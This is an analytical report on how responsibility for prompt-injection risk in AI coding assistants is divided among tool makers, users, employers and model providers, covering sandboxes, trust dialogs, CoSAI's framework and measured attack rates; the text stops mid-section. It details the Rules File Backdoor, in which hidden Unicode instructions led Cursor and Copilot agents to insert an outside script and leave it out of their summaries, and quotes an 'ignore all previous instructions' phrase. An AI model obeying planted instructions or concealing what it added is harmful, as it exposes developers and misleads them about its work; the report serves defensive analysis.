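The safeguards in coding tools have had many flaws. Liu and colleagues cite versions of Cursor in which some commands got past the allowlist even when it was empty, and a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's configuration run code before the trust dialog appeared. Pi, an agent studied by Barbaste and colleagues, has no built-in sandbox on principle. Its documentation argues that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A developer who wrongly believes she is protected may approve actions she would otherwise have checked.

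But most of these flaws are ordinary bugs. A programmer can fix the faulty check and add a test that catches the same mistake next time, which nobody can yet do for a model's tendency to follow planted text. A sandbox also gives an attacker a second barrier to get past after the model. Pi's warning justifies stating clearly what a sandbox doesn't cover, as VS Code now does, but it is a weak reason to ship without one. Pi's built-in tools run with all of the user's permissions by default, so a single successful injection can reach everything the user can.

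### Can a small plugin author afford it?

A volunteer is unlikely to write thousands of lines of sandbox code for three operating systems, but may not need to. Anthropic offers its sandbox software as a separate program that can also wrap MCP servers, and Pi's users can add it as an extension. Pi also comes with an example of about 80 lines that requires the user's approval before running dangerous commands. Users of a VS Code plugin can put the whole project in a container by adding one configuration file.

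Reusing existing components changes the earlier cost comparison, in which adding a warning was too much work for a volunteer's plugin. If the plugin's author could adapt a free component in a few days, he might become the least-cost avoider. An author who can't do that could leave out the ability to run commands, which would remove much of the danger but also some of the appeal. Small size is a poor excuse for a project like Hermes, which is among the largest that Barbaste and colleagues studied. Hermes leaves isolation to separate environments that users can choose to run it in.

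Tool makers of any size still face a harder problem. An assistant must be able to change the project's code to do its job, so planted text can still lead it to corrupt that code. Docker's *Workspace trust* points out that an agent in one of its sandboxes can change any file in the project, including the build scripts, and that by default those changes immediately appear on the developer's machine. Docker advises developers to review these changes as they would a contribution from someone they don't trust.

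## The case for placing the duty on users and their employers

Docker advises developers to check the assistant's work, and some tool makers would ask considerably more of them. A tool maker can't tell whether a project came from a colleague or a stranger on a forum, or whether the developer's laptop holds the password to a customer database. The developer decides which projects to open, which extensions to install and which changes to accept. Her employer can find out which secrets the laptop holds, and it often put them there itself.

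Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* states this view most plainly. Mindgard, a security company, had reported a flaw involving a harmful program in a project's main folder. Cursor answered that it follows a "shared responsibility model", in which "Customers decide which repositories, prompts, external content, MCP servers, rules, and tools to introduce" and Cursor provides controls to help them manage those choices. Its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, therefore generally excludes attacks that need malicious material to be in the project already. Mindgard's example was a planted program, not a prompt injection, but Cursor applies the policy to everything its agent reads.

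Even on this view, the tool maker has some duties. People disagree about how much it must do before the user can fairly be held responsible for her choice.

### The comparison with downloaded programs

Anyone who runs a program downloaded from the internet takes a familiar risk, since the program can do whatever its user can do. If the program turned out to be malicious, few people would blame the maker of the terminal. GitHub's *Application card*, a guide to using Copilot's agents responsibly, applies the same standard to its cloud agent, advising users to take the precautions they would take with any code containing material they "did not independently originate", such as rigorous testing and checks for security flaws.

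A coding assistant's commands run with the developer's privileges, so letting it read a stranger's project can be much like running a stranger's program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists malicious projects among the routes for prompt injection.

But a developer intends to run a program when she runs it, whereas she may not expect a paragraph of documentation to do anything when she opens a project to see how it works. Windows and macOS also don't leave downloads entirely to the user's judgement, since both warn her about many programs from unknown publishers before they run. The comparison therefore supports both caution from the user and a clear warning from the tool.

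### The Rules File Backdoor

In early 2025 the security company Pillar Security tested the limits of this responsibility. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a rules file containing instructions in Unicode characters that people can't see but a model can read. The visible text appeared to ask only for good practice in writing web pages, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*.

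The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent added a script from an outside site, as the hidden text instructed, and didn't mention the script in its reply. Copilot did the same. The hidden characters were also invisible in proposed changes on GitHub, so a project's maintainers could approve the file without seeing the instructions. Every developer who later used an assistant on the project would load the instructions too.

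Pillar contacted the two companies before publishing on 18 March 2025:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Pillar reported the problem to Cursor |
| 27 February | Cursor said it was investigating |
| 6 March | Cursor decided that the risk was the users' responsibility |
| 7 March | Pillar sent more detail and a demonstration |
| 8 March | Cursor repeated that this was not a vulnerability on its side |
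| 12 March | Pillar reported the problem to GitHub, which replied the same day that users must review and accept Copilot's suggestions |
| 1 May | GitHub began warning about hidden text on its website |

GitHub's reply has some merit. Although the instructions were invisible, a developer who read the finished page's code could find the script they produced. She would probably notice an unfamiliar web address in a page of 20 lines, but she would be less likely to notice it in a change covering 40 files. Karliner also warns that a poisoned file could contain instructions to add subtler faults, such as weak encryption or a login check with a gap. Cursor's answer is harder to defend, because Cursor made users responsible for a file whose dangerous part they could not see.

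Karliner reports no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work. Pillar, which sells AI security products and offers a free scanner for rules files, recommends examining these files strictly, as OWASP does, but that requires a tool that reveals hidden characters.

In May, GitHub's website began displaying a warning on any file that contains hidden Unicode text, making it easier for users to check files for such text. GitHub (2025) refers readers to Pillar's research. The user must then open the file in an editor that shows the characters, such as VS Code, and decide whether they belong there. *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* describes a similar warning that GitHub introduced in 2021 for text that changes reading direction.

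The new warning appears on GitHub's website, so a developer who clones a project from the command line may never see it. It also misses some Unicode tricks. In daniel.haxx.se's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), the maintainer of the data-transfer program curl told a reader that the warning didn't help with his own case. GitHub told him it was working on a fix.

GitHub says it removes hidden characters and HTML comments, which a web page would not display, from user input before its cloud agent receives it. GitHub describes this filter for issues (bug reports and task requests) and the comments people leave for the agent. A rules file reaches the agent by a different route.

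Pillar's timeline includes GitHub's warning but lists no later change by Cursor. *Agent Security*, Cursor's current guide to the agent's protections, doesn't mention hidden characters. Cursor's approval step for configuration files doesn't help when the poisoned file comes with the project.

### What product documentation asks users to check

The large companies now give users fairly specific instructions:

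- Anthropic tells users of Claude Code: "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." It also asks them to verify changes to critical files, avoid feeding untrusted content directly to Claude, and use virtual machines for scripts, especially those that contact outside web services.
- OpenAI's *Agent internet access* asks users of its cloud agent to permit only the web addresses a task needs, and to "always review Codex's outputs and work log." It recommends pointing Codex only at trusted resources. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that users should treat web results as untrusted, even though Codex by default takes them from an index that OpenAI maintains.
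- GitHub tells users of Copilot's command-line tool: "You are ultimately responsible for the commands you allow the agent to run." They should take particular care with commands that change or delete files.
- Google, in Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, asks users to review what a project would load, so that they "only grant trust to projects that you know are safe."
- Cursor advises keeping work under version control so that users can undo the agent's changes. Its instruction for projects from unknown sources is "For untrusted repos, use a basic text editor instead."

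Some of these duties are much easier than others. A developer can keep her work under version control with almost no effort, and she can usually limit an agent to a few web addresses. Reviewing all of Codex's output and its work log takes far longer, and could use up much of the time the agent saved. Cursor's advice about text editors is clear and safe, but it amounts to telling her not to use Cursor on such a project.

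Product changes have also made some of the instructions harder to apply. Anthropic's sentence is about what a user does before approving an action, but in Claude Code's default auto mode she may have nothing to approve. In August 2026, Anthropic still introduced the duty by saying that Claude Code has only the permissions the user grants it, but that line was gone from the page by the end of October. A user can still read the finished code, but she can no longer be the main check on each command unless she changes the mode.

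Google's instructions depend on which product the developer has. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* says that Gemini CLI stopped serving several kinds of individual account on 18 June 2026, and that Google directed their users to its Antigravity products. Companies with Standard or Enterprise subscriptions kept their access. According to Mindgard, Antigravity's trust dialog warns that the product "may cause an AI agent to take unsafe actions" because of what a project's files contain.

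### Cline's case for visible actions

In *Ignore all previous instructions and give me a recipe for carrot cake*, the company behind Cline, an open-source coding agent, argues for leaving decisions to users. It compares prompt injection to phishing, because tool makers can't block every deceptive instruction, just as employers can't stop every deceptive email. The company thinks the best response is to let people see what the agent is doing and intervene when it goes wrong.

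The coding assistant Cline shows users the agent's commands, file changes and requests to other tools, along with the model's output. Its source code is open, so users can also check how the program works. Its Auto-Approve feature lets them decide which actions may proceed without their approval. Cline accepts that careless use "opens doors you may not want opened", but adds, "That's your choice". One default can't suit every user, because a developer trying out an idea on an empty machine can accept risks that would be foolish on a bank's payment system.

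Cline gives employers ways to share the duty with individual users. Administrators on its Teams plan can restrict tools, model providers and automatic approval. They can also limit the agent to code and documentation their company already owns, which removes many of the places where strangers can plant text. Cline regards reliability in general as an obligation shared by model developers, hosting companies and the firms that build on their models.

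Visibility helps against an attack like Pillar's, because a display of every file change would include the script that the assistant's summary left out. But a user who has turned on Auto-Approve may see the change only after it has happened, which is too late to prevent the theft of a password. Cline partly concedes this when it says developers must rely on "architecture that limits what 'disobedience' can do." That is close to the argument for containment, and it implies that openness is a weak substitute for a sandbox.

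Cline also expects experienced users to learn to recognize when an agent's reasoning is drifting. People who watch the agent closely may learn this, but that does little for beginners or for people running several agents at once.

### What an employer can do

A developer in a large company often can't choose her tools or the permissions on her accounts, although many discussions treat her and her employer as a single "user". Her employer can protect her in ways that don't depend on her paying attention.

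An employer can apply security settings centrally to everyone in the company, including the least careful person. OpenAI (2026) describes how it does this with Codex for its own staff. Administrators set requirements that users cannot override, including that Codex must run in a sandbox. The network policy allows expected web addresses, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A lone developer could choose similar settings, but she could also switch them off when a deadline approached.

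An employer can also approve extensions for everyone. Anthropic lets organisations turn off Claude Code's auto mode and restrict which MCP servers it may run. Anthropic warns that a project's own list of servers doesn't show every server a session can load, because plugins and settings outside the project can add more. A developer who checked that list could therefore still miss one. A central list of permitted servers covers servers from all of these sources.

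Credentials matter even more, because they determine how much a successful attacker can steal. Willison recommends that any credentials an agent can see belong to accounts outside the live system and have strict spending limits. A freelancer can do this with her own accounts, but in a company the employer usually decides which accounts exist and what each may do.

An employer can also issue credentials that expire quickly. In its hosted cloud sessions, Anthropic gives the machine a short-lived session credential and keeps the user's GitHub credential elsewhere. A stolen session credential would probably be useless by the next day, but a thief might be able to use it within minutes, so it also needs narrow permissions.

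For agents that run without supervision, NVIDIA recommends isolated virtual machines with limited network access. It also suggests using Cursor's business controls to disable automatic commands or restrict them to an approved list. An employer that runs Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own machines gains control, but Anthropic makes it responsible for isolation, outgoing connections and Git credentials, which Anthropic would otherwise handle.

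An employer can also look for attacks after they happen. OpenAI's Codex can export logs of users' requests, approval decisions, the results of actions and blocked connections. OpenAI feeds these logs to an AI system that helps its security team tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. Few individual developers have anyone to read such logs.

These powers make the argument for placing the duty on employers stronger than the one for placing it on individual users. The employer controls the company's credentials and is among the first to lose if someone steals them, so by Ross Anderson's rule its incentives are fairly good, though its customers may suffer too. But some of these controls come only with business plans, and a volunteer or a two-person firm may have no administrator. Central settings also can't fix a poor product, since an employer can require a sandbox only if the tool has one.

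### Text that users cannot see

The main objection to placing the duty on users is that they can't review text they can't see. Pillar's hidden instructions are the extreme case, but ordinary text can also go unseen. An assistant may load a rules file before the developer has typed anything, and she may not know the file exists. It would be unreasonable to say she chose to introduce its contents.

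Defenders of user responsibility can reply that vendors should make the text visible and still leave the decision to the user. GitHub's warning does this. Gemini CLI's trust dialog goes further. It first scans a project and lists the commands, MCP servers, skills and other additions it would load. According to its documentation, the dialog also flags dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. But the documented list does not include the text of rules files, so it would not have exposed Pillar's instructions.

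Snowflake, a data company with its own coding agent, blocks the agent from accessing files or loading a project's instructions until the user trusts the project. This gives the user a chance to look at the project before a stranger's text can influence the agent.

This is a good reply, but it puts the first duty on the tool maker. The user becomes responsible only once the tool has shown her what she is accepting, and several products don't reliably do that. The trust features in Gemini CLI and Cursor are off by default. Anthropic says that Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which developers use for automated jobs, shows neither the trust dialog nor the separate question about a project's MCP servers. When Gemini CLI's trust feature is on, it instead stops such jobs with an error if the folder is untrusted, unless somebody has deliberately told it to skip the check.

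Users also need a realistic way to refuse to trust a project. Mindgard objects that Antigravity's users must trust a project before they can use any of the product's core functions, so acceptance is "effectively the entry point to the product". Restricted mode in both Cursor and VS Code disables the assistant, so a developer who wants its help understanding a stranger's code has to trust the code first. A read-only mode would give her a better choice. Codex has one, and OpenAI says Codex may start in that mode until the user explicitly trusts the folder.

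Even when users have a fair choice, showing them the text helps only if they can judge it, which is doubtful when they face many such questions a day. A simpler solution for hidden characters is for the tool to remove suspicious hidden text from the copy it sends to the model, much as GitHub's cloud agent does with comments. The project's files would stay unchanged, because some hidden characters have legitimate uses, for example in emoji and several writing systems, and a tool can't safely delete them all. This would take a decision away from the user, but very few developers want an assistant to obey instructions they cannot read.

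## The case for a written division of responsibility

Cursor told Mindgard that it follows a "shared responsibility model", a phrase from cloud computing. Cloud companies publish documents that divide security work between themselves and their customers, so both sides know before an attack who was supposed to prevent it. Some security specialists accept that AI providers, tool makers and users all have security work to do, and want a similar document that sets out each group's share.

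Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) takes this view after its author's company reported weaknesses it had found in several AI tools over six to eight months. The vendors almost universally replied, "It's not our problem." They took responsibility for the model itself but treated prompt injection as outside the scope of their security programmes. Pillar got much the same answer from Cursor and GitHub about its poisoned rules file.

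### How cloud companies divide the work

In its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, takes responsibility for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, its hardware and the software that splits one machine among many customers. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes their data, applications and firewall settings.

Where the line falls depends on what the customer rents. Google Cloud describes three main kinds of service:

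- With infrastructure, the customer rents virtual machines and storage, installs everything else and does most of the security work.
- With a platform, the provider also runs the environment in which the customer's own application operates. The two share responsibility for the application's controls and for managing who has access.
- With finished software, such as Google Workspace, the provider does most of the work.

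The customer is always responsible for its data and access rules. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* adds the customer's devices, which matters for coding assistants because many run on the developer's laptop.

Some controls fall to both AWS and its customers. AWS patches its infrastructure, and customers patch the operating systems they install on it. AWS calls this a shared control, but each party is solely responsible for its own patching.

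The comparison with AI is imperfect because a document can change how a language model behaves. AWS can secure a server without knowing what a customer keeps on it, since stored documents don't affect the server's behavior. With a language model, the provider's and customer's responsibilities overlap in the context window, so they are harder to separate.

### Early versions for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that issues security guidance, published an early attempt at such a division in July 2023. In *Generative AI*, Manral (2023) kept the three kinds of service and set out who filters prompts in each. On infrastructure, the customer does all the filtering. On a platform, the provider can supply some safeguards and the customer handles the rest. For finished software, Manral still gives "a lot of the prompt filtering" to what he calls the AI service user. He defines that user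 as an organisation that builds applications with AI services, so it isn't clear whether he means the company that makes the finished software or the one that buys it.

Microsoft divides an AI product into the platform that runs the model, the application people use, and the usage itself. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. The application needs a safety system that inspects the content going to the model and the application's interactions with plugins. Under this division, the tool maker is responsible for a rules file, because the tool loads it and sends it to the model.

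Microsoft's other pages are harder to reconcile. *Shared responsibility in the cloud* makes customers of AI services accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks", whatever kind of service they use. *Artificial Intelligence overview* says that for finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including its plugins and safety systems. A Microsoft blog post labels protection against malicious prompts "Shared (Customer/Microsoft)". An employer that read all three could not easily tell who is responsible for an injection in Copilot.

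The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance has since become much more detailed. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a catalogue of 247 security objectives that records who owns each one and includes a control against prompt injection. The catalogue comes with separate guidance for model providers, application providers, cloud providers, AI customers and the companies that run the layer connecting models to applications. Under the definitions in the Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, the maker of a coding assistant would be an application provider.

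### CoSAI's five layers and one rule

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved its own division on 26 May 2026. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) has five layers:

- Business and usage covers an organisation's policies, its training of staff and its legal compliance.
- Information covers the data that an AI system uses and who may use it.
- Application covers the product built around the model, including its plugins and safeguards.
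- Platform covers the services that run the model.
- Model provider covers the model's training, testing and documentation.

CoSAI also defines eight roles. Four are for companies that supply the technology: the model provider, the operator that serves the model's responses, the platform provider, and the agentic provider, which supplies the software that lets a model plan and use tools. The others are the application developer, the data provider, the user, and the people who govern an organisation's use of AI. One company can hold several roles. For Claude Code, Anthropic is at least the model provider, the agentic provider and the application developer.

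The central rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party, who must answer for it even if others do some of the work. For plugins and data connections, for example, CoSAI makes the application developer (here, the tool maker) accountable and the user or her organisation "responsible", which in this kind of chart means doing the work. So the user might be expected to vet an MCP server before connecting it, while the tool maker still answers for how connections work.

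This leaves less to customers than Cursor's version of shared responsibility does. Robert Chuvala, a security consultant who applied the framework to Anthropic's products, takes a position closer to Cursor's. In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, Chuvala (2026) assigns responsibility for every MCP server connected to Claude to whoever deployed it. He writes mainly for companies that build their own applications on Claude, which CoSAI calls application developers. His reading is less convincing for someone who only adds a server to Claude Code. Neither CoSAI nor Anthropic has endorsed it.

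CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection that gets past the safeguards of a company's public chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. Each party answers for something different:

- The model provider answers for how susceptible the base model is to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections that contain the damage, such as keeping one customer's processes apart from another's.
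- The application developer answers for the safeguards, the checks on input and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a plan for incidents.

Most of this also applies to the cloned project with the planted line. But the chatbot's developer knows which database the chatbot is connected to, whereas a tool maker can't write a rule for the particular cloud credentials on a stranger's laptop. It has to rely on general defaults, such as a sandbox.

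### Who answers for each kind of text

An appendix to the framework is more useful for coding assistants because it divides accountability by the kind of text that reaches the model. In it, CoSAI describes the accountable party as the person responsible for the state of the input.

| Text in the context window | Infrastructure | Platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types or supplies | Customer | Customer | Customer |
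| System prompt (standing instructions) | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for calling tools | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

CoSAI treats prompts for planning and for coordinating several steps the same way as prompts for calling tools. As the product becomes more complete, the model provider's duties stay the same and the customer's decrease, until the customer is responsible only for the user's own input.

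To apply the matrix, someone first has to decide what kind of service a coding assistant is. CoSAI lists GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude as finished software. The April article in Security Boulevard puts copilots and plugin systems under platforms, where vendors must enforce sandboxing and permissions while customers vet the extensions. Claude Code fits neither description well, because Anthropic supplies the whole application but its commands run on a machine that the developer or her employer manages.

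Treating Claude Code and Cursor as finished software, and the free plugin as an application on a model provider's platform, gives these results for the rules-file example:

| Arrangement | Rules file as user input | Rules file as retrieved document | Prompts for calling tools | Built-in safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User or employer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Cursor with another company's model | User or employer | Cursor | Cursor | The model's provider |
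| Free plugin with the user's own API key | User | Shared | The volunteer | The model's provider |

Cursor sells finished software to developers and is also a customer of the companies whose models it calls. CoSAI allows for this, saying that an application developer also acts as a customer of the providers above it. Cursor is responsible for the system prompt both as a customer on the model provider's platform and as the application developer serving its own users. This makes sense because Cursor writes the prompt.

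The chain can include more companies. If an employer reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Chuvala holds AWS accountable for the platform and Anthropic for the model. The employer would then have to ask AWS, not Anthropic, for evidence about how the platform is run.

### Is a rules file user input or a retrieved document?

For Claude Code and Cursor, this classification determines whether the user or the tool maker is responsible for the planted line. The framework doesn't mention rules files, and either answer is defensible.

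CoSAI describes user input as a "raw query/data", and a developer who writes her own rules file supplies data much as she would by typing it. Claude Code also delivers the file as a user message. But the tool found the planted line on disk and loaded it without being asked, which is closer to retrieval. Still, retrieval normally means searching for documents that suit a question, whereas a rules file loads every time.

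The rules file could even count as a system prompt, since CoSAI describes system prompts as "instructions, persona" and the file consists of instructions. That reading makes the tool maker accountable in finished software, as the retrieval reading does, and the customer accountable on a platform.

The tool's label for the text is a poor way to choose between these readings, because the tool maker picks the label. If a user message always counted as user input, a company could make its customers accountable for any file by changing how the tool sends it. A better test is who decided to put the text in the context window. A developer who wrote the rules file, or read and accepted it, made that decision. If the file arrived with a stranger's project and loaded before she saw it, the tool maker did. As with trust dialogs, accountability would pass to the user only once the tool had shown her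 the whole file.

The matrix also omits the maintainers who accepted the planted line into the project. CoSAI's "data provider" role comes closest, since it includes anyone who supplies data for a model to use and makes them responsible for tracking where the data came from. But maintainers publish code for anyone to copy. Many have no agreement with a tool maker and don't know which assistants will read their files.

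### Responsibility also moves with autonomy

A separate part of the framework grades AI agents from level 0, where they only provide information, to level 5, where they make decisions across several areas without supervision. At levels 0 and 1, the user or her organisation is primarily accountable for what the agent does, because a person starts or approves every operation. CoSAI's example of level 1 is code completion. At levels 2 and 3, accountability moves to the application developer, who must supply a working approval process or enforce limits.

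Claude Code crosses this boundary when the user changes a setting. In manual mode, the user approves each command, which could be level 1 or level 2 depending on whether the approvals count as starting single steps or as accepting the agent's plan. In auto mode, the default in many sessions, the assistant works within limits that Anthropic's software enforces. That looks like level 3, so Anthropic would be accountable for the agent's behavior.

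A developer who switches off her approval prompts takes more risk and becomes less accountable for it, which is an odd incentive. CoSAI partly deals with this by keeping organisations accountable for setting the boundaries of the most autonomous agents. An employer that permits auto mode on a laptop full of customer passwords would still be accountable for that decision. Chuvala points out that an enterprise's contract with Anthropic doesn't set those boundaries, and he calls the missing policy the most important document for a company that runs agents on Claude.

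### What does "Shared" mean when only one party can be accountable?

For platforms, the matrix marks retrieved documents "Shared", although the framework requires a single accountable party. CoSAI defines "Shared" to mean that both parties have "defined, complementary obligations". This resembles AWS's account of patching, a shared control that consists of two separate jobs.

If that is what CoSAI means, the cell is incomplete, because the matrix doesn't say which part of handling a retrieved document belongs to the customer and which to the platform. AWS, by contrast, says which systems each side patches. *CoSAI Wizards*, an online tool based on draft 0.7 of the framework, uses "Shared" for those who do or support the work and "Primary" for the accountable owner. By those definitions, nobody is accountable for retrieved documents on a platform.

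The framework departs from its rule again at autonomy levels 4 and 5, where the agentic provider takes on "shared accountability with the application developer" for the agent's behaviour. This does no harm when one company fills both roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. It could matter a great deal for a small product built on another company's agent software.

Chuvala's remedy is to divide the activities more finely until each has one owner. In his example, a company runs its application with one vendor and gets its model from another. Keeping the application running and keeping the model available are separate activities, and trouble starts when people treat them as the same.

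The same method works reasonably well on the rules file. The developer, or an employer with a policy on outside projects, is responsible for the decision to open this one. The tool maker is responsible for when the file loads, how the tool labels it and whether the user can see where it came from. The model provider is responsible for how often the model obeys an instruction planted in a rules file. This list assigns each responsibility to one party instead of calling it "shared". However, it is too long for a single table cell, and someone has to keep it up to date because each new feature in the tool would need another entry.

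### Who answers for a free plugin?

By CoSAI's definitions, the volunteer who maintains a free plugin is an application developer, because he builds a product around someone else's model. He is probably also the agentic provider, because his code runs the loop in which the model calls tools. Neither definition requires that he be paid. He would therefore have primary responsibility for safety controls around the assistant's actions, as Cursor would.

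More strangely, the matrix makes the customer responsible for the system prompt on a platform. The user looks like the customer because she holds the account with the model provider and pays the bills, but the volunteer wrote the prompt, and the user may never have read it. "Customer" can only sensibly mean whoever builds on the platform. CoSAI doesn't say so, perhaps because it had companies in mind, where the builder and the account holder are usually the same.

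Many open-source maintainers would reject the role in any case. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, compares some free software to a gift, which it says people must treat very differently from a product. Some maintainers don't want to be paid, because payment would bring extra responsibility. LeadDev wants maintainers and users to work together on writing warnings about software risks. It gives the example of Log4J, a widely used free logging component that came with no warning that it was effectively an open communications channel.

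An open-source maintainer writing in Superuser similarly argues that each deployer is ultimately responsible for deciding which threats to guard against, because a project's developers can't know how people will use it. But the maintainer says the developers owe deployers a written security model that explains what the project protects against, what it doesn't, and which settings change this.

That seems a fair minimum for a plugin too. A volunteer would need only an afternoon to write down that his plugin loads rules files without asking and runs commands with the user's privileges. An employer that approves the plugin for its staff could then name itself as accountable for using it. A developer working alone would have to do the same, and in practice she would carry most of the risk. If the volunteer were called accountable for the safeguards, he still wouldn't have time to build them,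 and she still wouldn't have anyone to complain to.

### Does naming an owner stop a duty from becoming nobody's?

The oldest complaint about these models is that when everybody is responsible, nobody is. Anton Chuvakin, who later contributed to CoSAI's framework, collected the failures of the cloud version in Security Boulevard's *Where Does Shared Responsibility Model for Security Breaks in the Real World?* (2022). He thinks the complaint is too simple, and separates responsibility, which parties can share, from accountability, which he doubts they can. But several of the failures he lists would look familiar to users of coding assistants:

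- Providers push a task onto customers who are much less able to do it.
- A provider limits what customers can do to protect themselves and still holds them responsible.
- A product ships with a weak default, and it is unclear whether to blame the provider or the customer who left it alone.
- With three or more parties involved, each assumes that one of the others has dealt with the problem.

Chuvakin also finds the division of responsibility least clear for platforms, where CoSAI's matrix uses the label "Shared". Coding assistants nearly always involve at least three parties. When Cursor runs another company's model on an employer's laptop, any of the three could be at fault for a missing check on rules files.

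CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes how, after an incident today, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limits. If every layer has an owner, people can ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns the fix?" instead of whose fault it was.

A written division of responsibility is a good way to stop each party from assuming that another has acted. If it lists a tool maker as responsible for "loading of rules files", that tool maker can't easily tell Pillar that users are responsible. The assignments also have some credibility because the industry helped to choose them. People from Google, Amazon and Anthropic reviewed CoSAI's framework, which still makes model providers accountable for their models' susceptibility to injection. CoSAI adds that the document doesn't necessarily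 represent the views of its members or reviewers.

The reply is weaker once an attack has succeeded. Every current model follows some planted instructions, so after any successful injection the model's resistance has failed, and usually the tool's controls have too. Asking which layer's controls failed will therefore often point to two or three parties. To choose between them, people need to know how much resistance each layer should have provided, and the framework doesn't specify this. It holds a provider accountable for susceptibility whether its model follows 1% of planted instructions or 40%. Without a stated standard, no one can show that the provider at 40% did its job badly.

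The roles in a written division can also be too broad. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) objects that existing frameworks stop at "the enterprise", although the developers who set up an AI workflow make some of the most consequential decisions. CoSAI defines separate roles for users and for those who govern an organisation's AI, but its responsibility tables merge them into one column, "End User/Organization". The tables could therefore group a developer with the employer who chose her tool, permissions and credentials.

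The article's larger objection is that nobody can rely on a named owner without proof that the owner has done the work. It calls for independent audits like those cloud companies already undergo. CoSAI agrees that each assignment needs evidence and lists what customers should request from each kind of vendor, though it doesn't require all of that evidence to come from outsiders.

Google Cloud has doubts about the shared responsibility model used in cloud computing. It says that the model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes", that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration, and that each side's duties during an incident are hard to define. It prefers what it calls shared fate, in which the provider also supplies secure starting configurations, clear recommendations and help with insurance. Google has a commercial interest in presenting itself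 as a partner, but its point about configuration fits coding assistants well, because shipping a tool with safe settings protects a developer more than telling her that she is accountable for her settings.

CoSAI's framework is voluntary and doesn't define consequences for an accountable party that fails to meet its responsibilities. It leaves penalties, liability and repair to regulation, contracts and each organisation's policies, and advises organisations to settle these matters in their contracts with vendors. An employer that buys Cursor for a thousand developers may be able to negotiate such terms, but a developer who downloads a free plugin usually gets only its licence.

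## Can models resist injected instructions well enough for others to rely on them?

CoSAI's framework holds model providers accountable for how often their models follow planted text, but it sets no acceptable rate. That rate also matters to tool makers and users. If a model almost never obeyed the planted line in a rules file, a volunteer could reasonably publish a plugin without a sandbox, and a developer could open a stranger's project without much worry. If models obey such lines from time to time, the tool has to limit what the assistant can do, however well the provider has trained the model.

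### The rates in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests in which 41% to 84% of attacks on Cursor and Copilot succeeded. The researchers wrote 314 malicious instructions, covering 70 techniques from a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and planted them in rules files. For each instruction, a program called AIShellJack opened a project in the editor, gave the assistant an ordinary task and recorded the commands the assistant ran.

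Only Cursor's Auto mode, which picks the model itself, was tested on all five codebases, and 67% to 84% of the attacks on it succeeded. The researchers tested Copilot on one codebase with two models, and 41% of attacks succeeded with one and 52% with the other. They ran each test once and set both editors to run commands without asking. A developer who approved each command would have had another chance to stop the attack.

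On the codebase tested in both editors, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 69% of the time in Cursor and 52% in Copilot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 77% and 41%. The choice of editor made a large difference for each model and changed which one looked safer, from Claude in Cursor to Gemini in Copilot. A provider's published rate is therefore only a rough guide to how its model will behave in another company's product.

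Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages are a starting point and say little about current risk.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Liu and colleagues also changed the wording around 20 of their instructions. With some wordings, 17 or 19 of the 20 attacks on Cursor succeeded. With another, none did, and a tester who had tried only that wording would have concluded that Cursor was safe. Changing the developer's own request made little difference.

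In a fixed test, the tester collects a set of attacks and replays them against each new model. This takes little effort and compares models fairly if none of them was trained on the attacks. But if few attacks succeed, that only shows that the model resists those particular attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what fails and tries something else, as a real attacker would.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, found that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection. In the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model on 1 September 2026, Anthropic cites the study when it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

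Contests in which people attack AI agents are another source of new attacks. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public one. The researchers come from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Gray Swan turns attacks from such contests into a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed test, but Gray Swan regularly adds new attacks to this one.

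### How current models do on the fixed test

The version of Gray Swan's benchmark in the Fable 5.1 card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover coding, using other tools, and operating a computer through its graphical interface. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models and ran the test itself. Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection were off, but its general safety filters were on.

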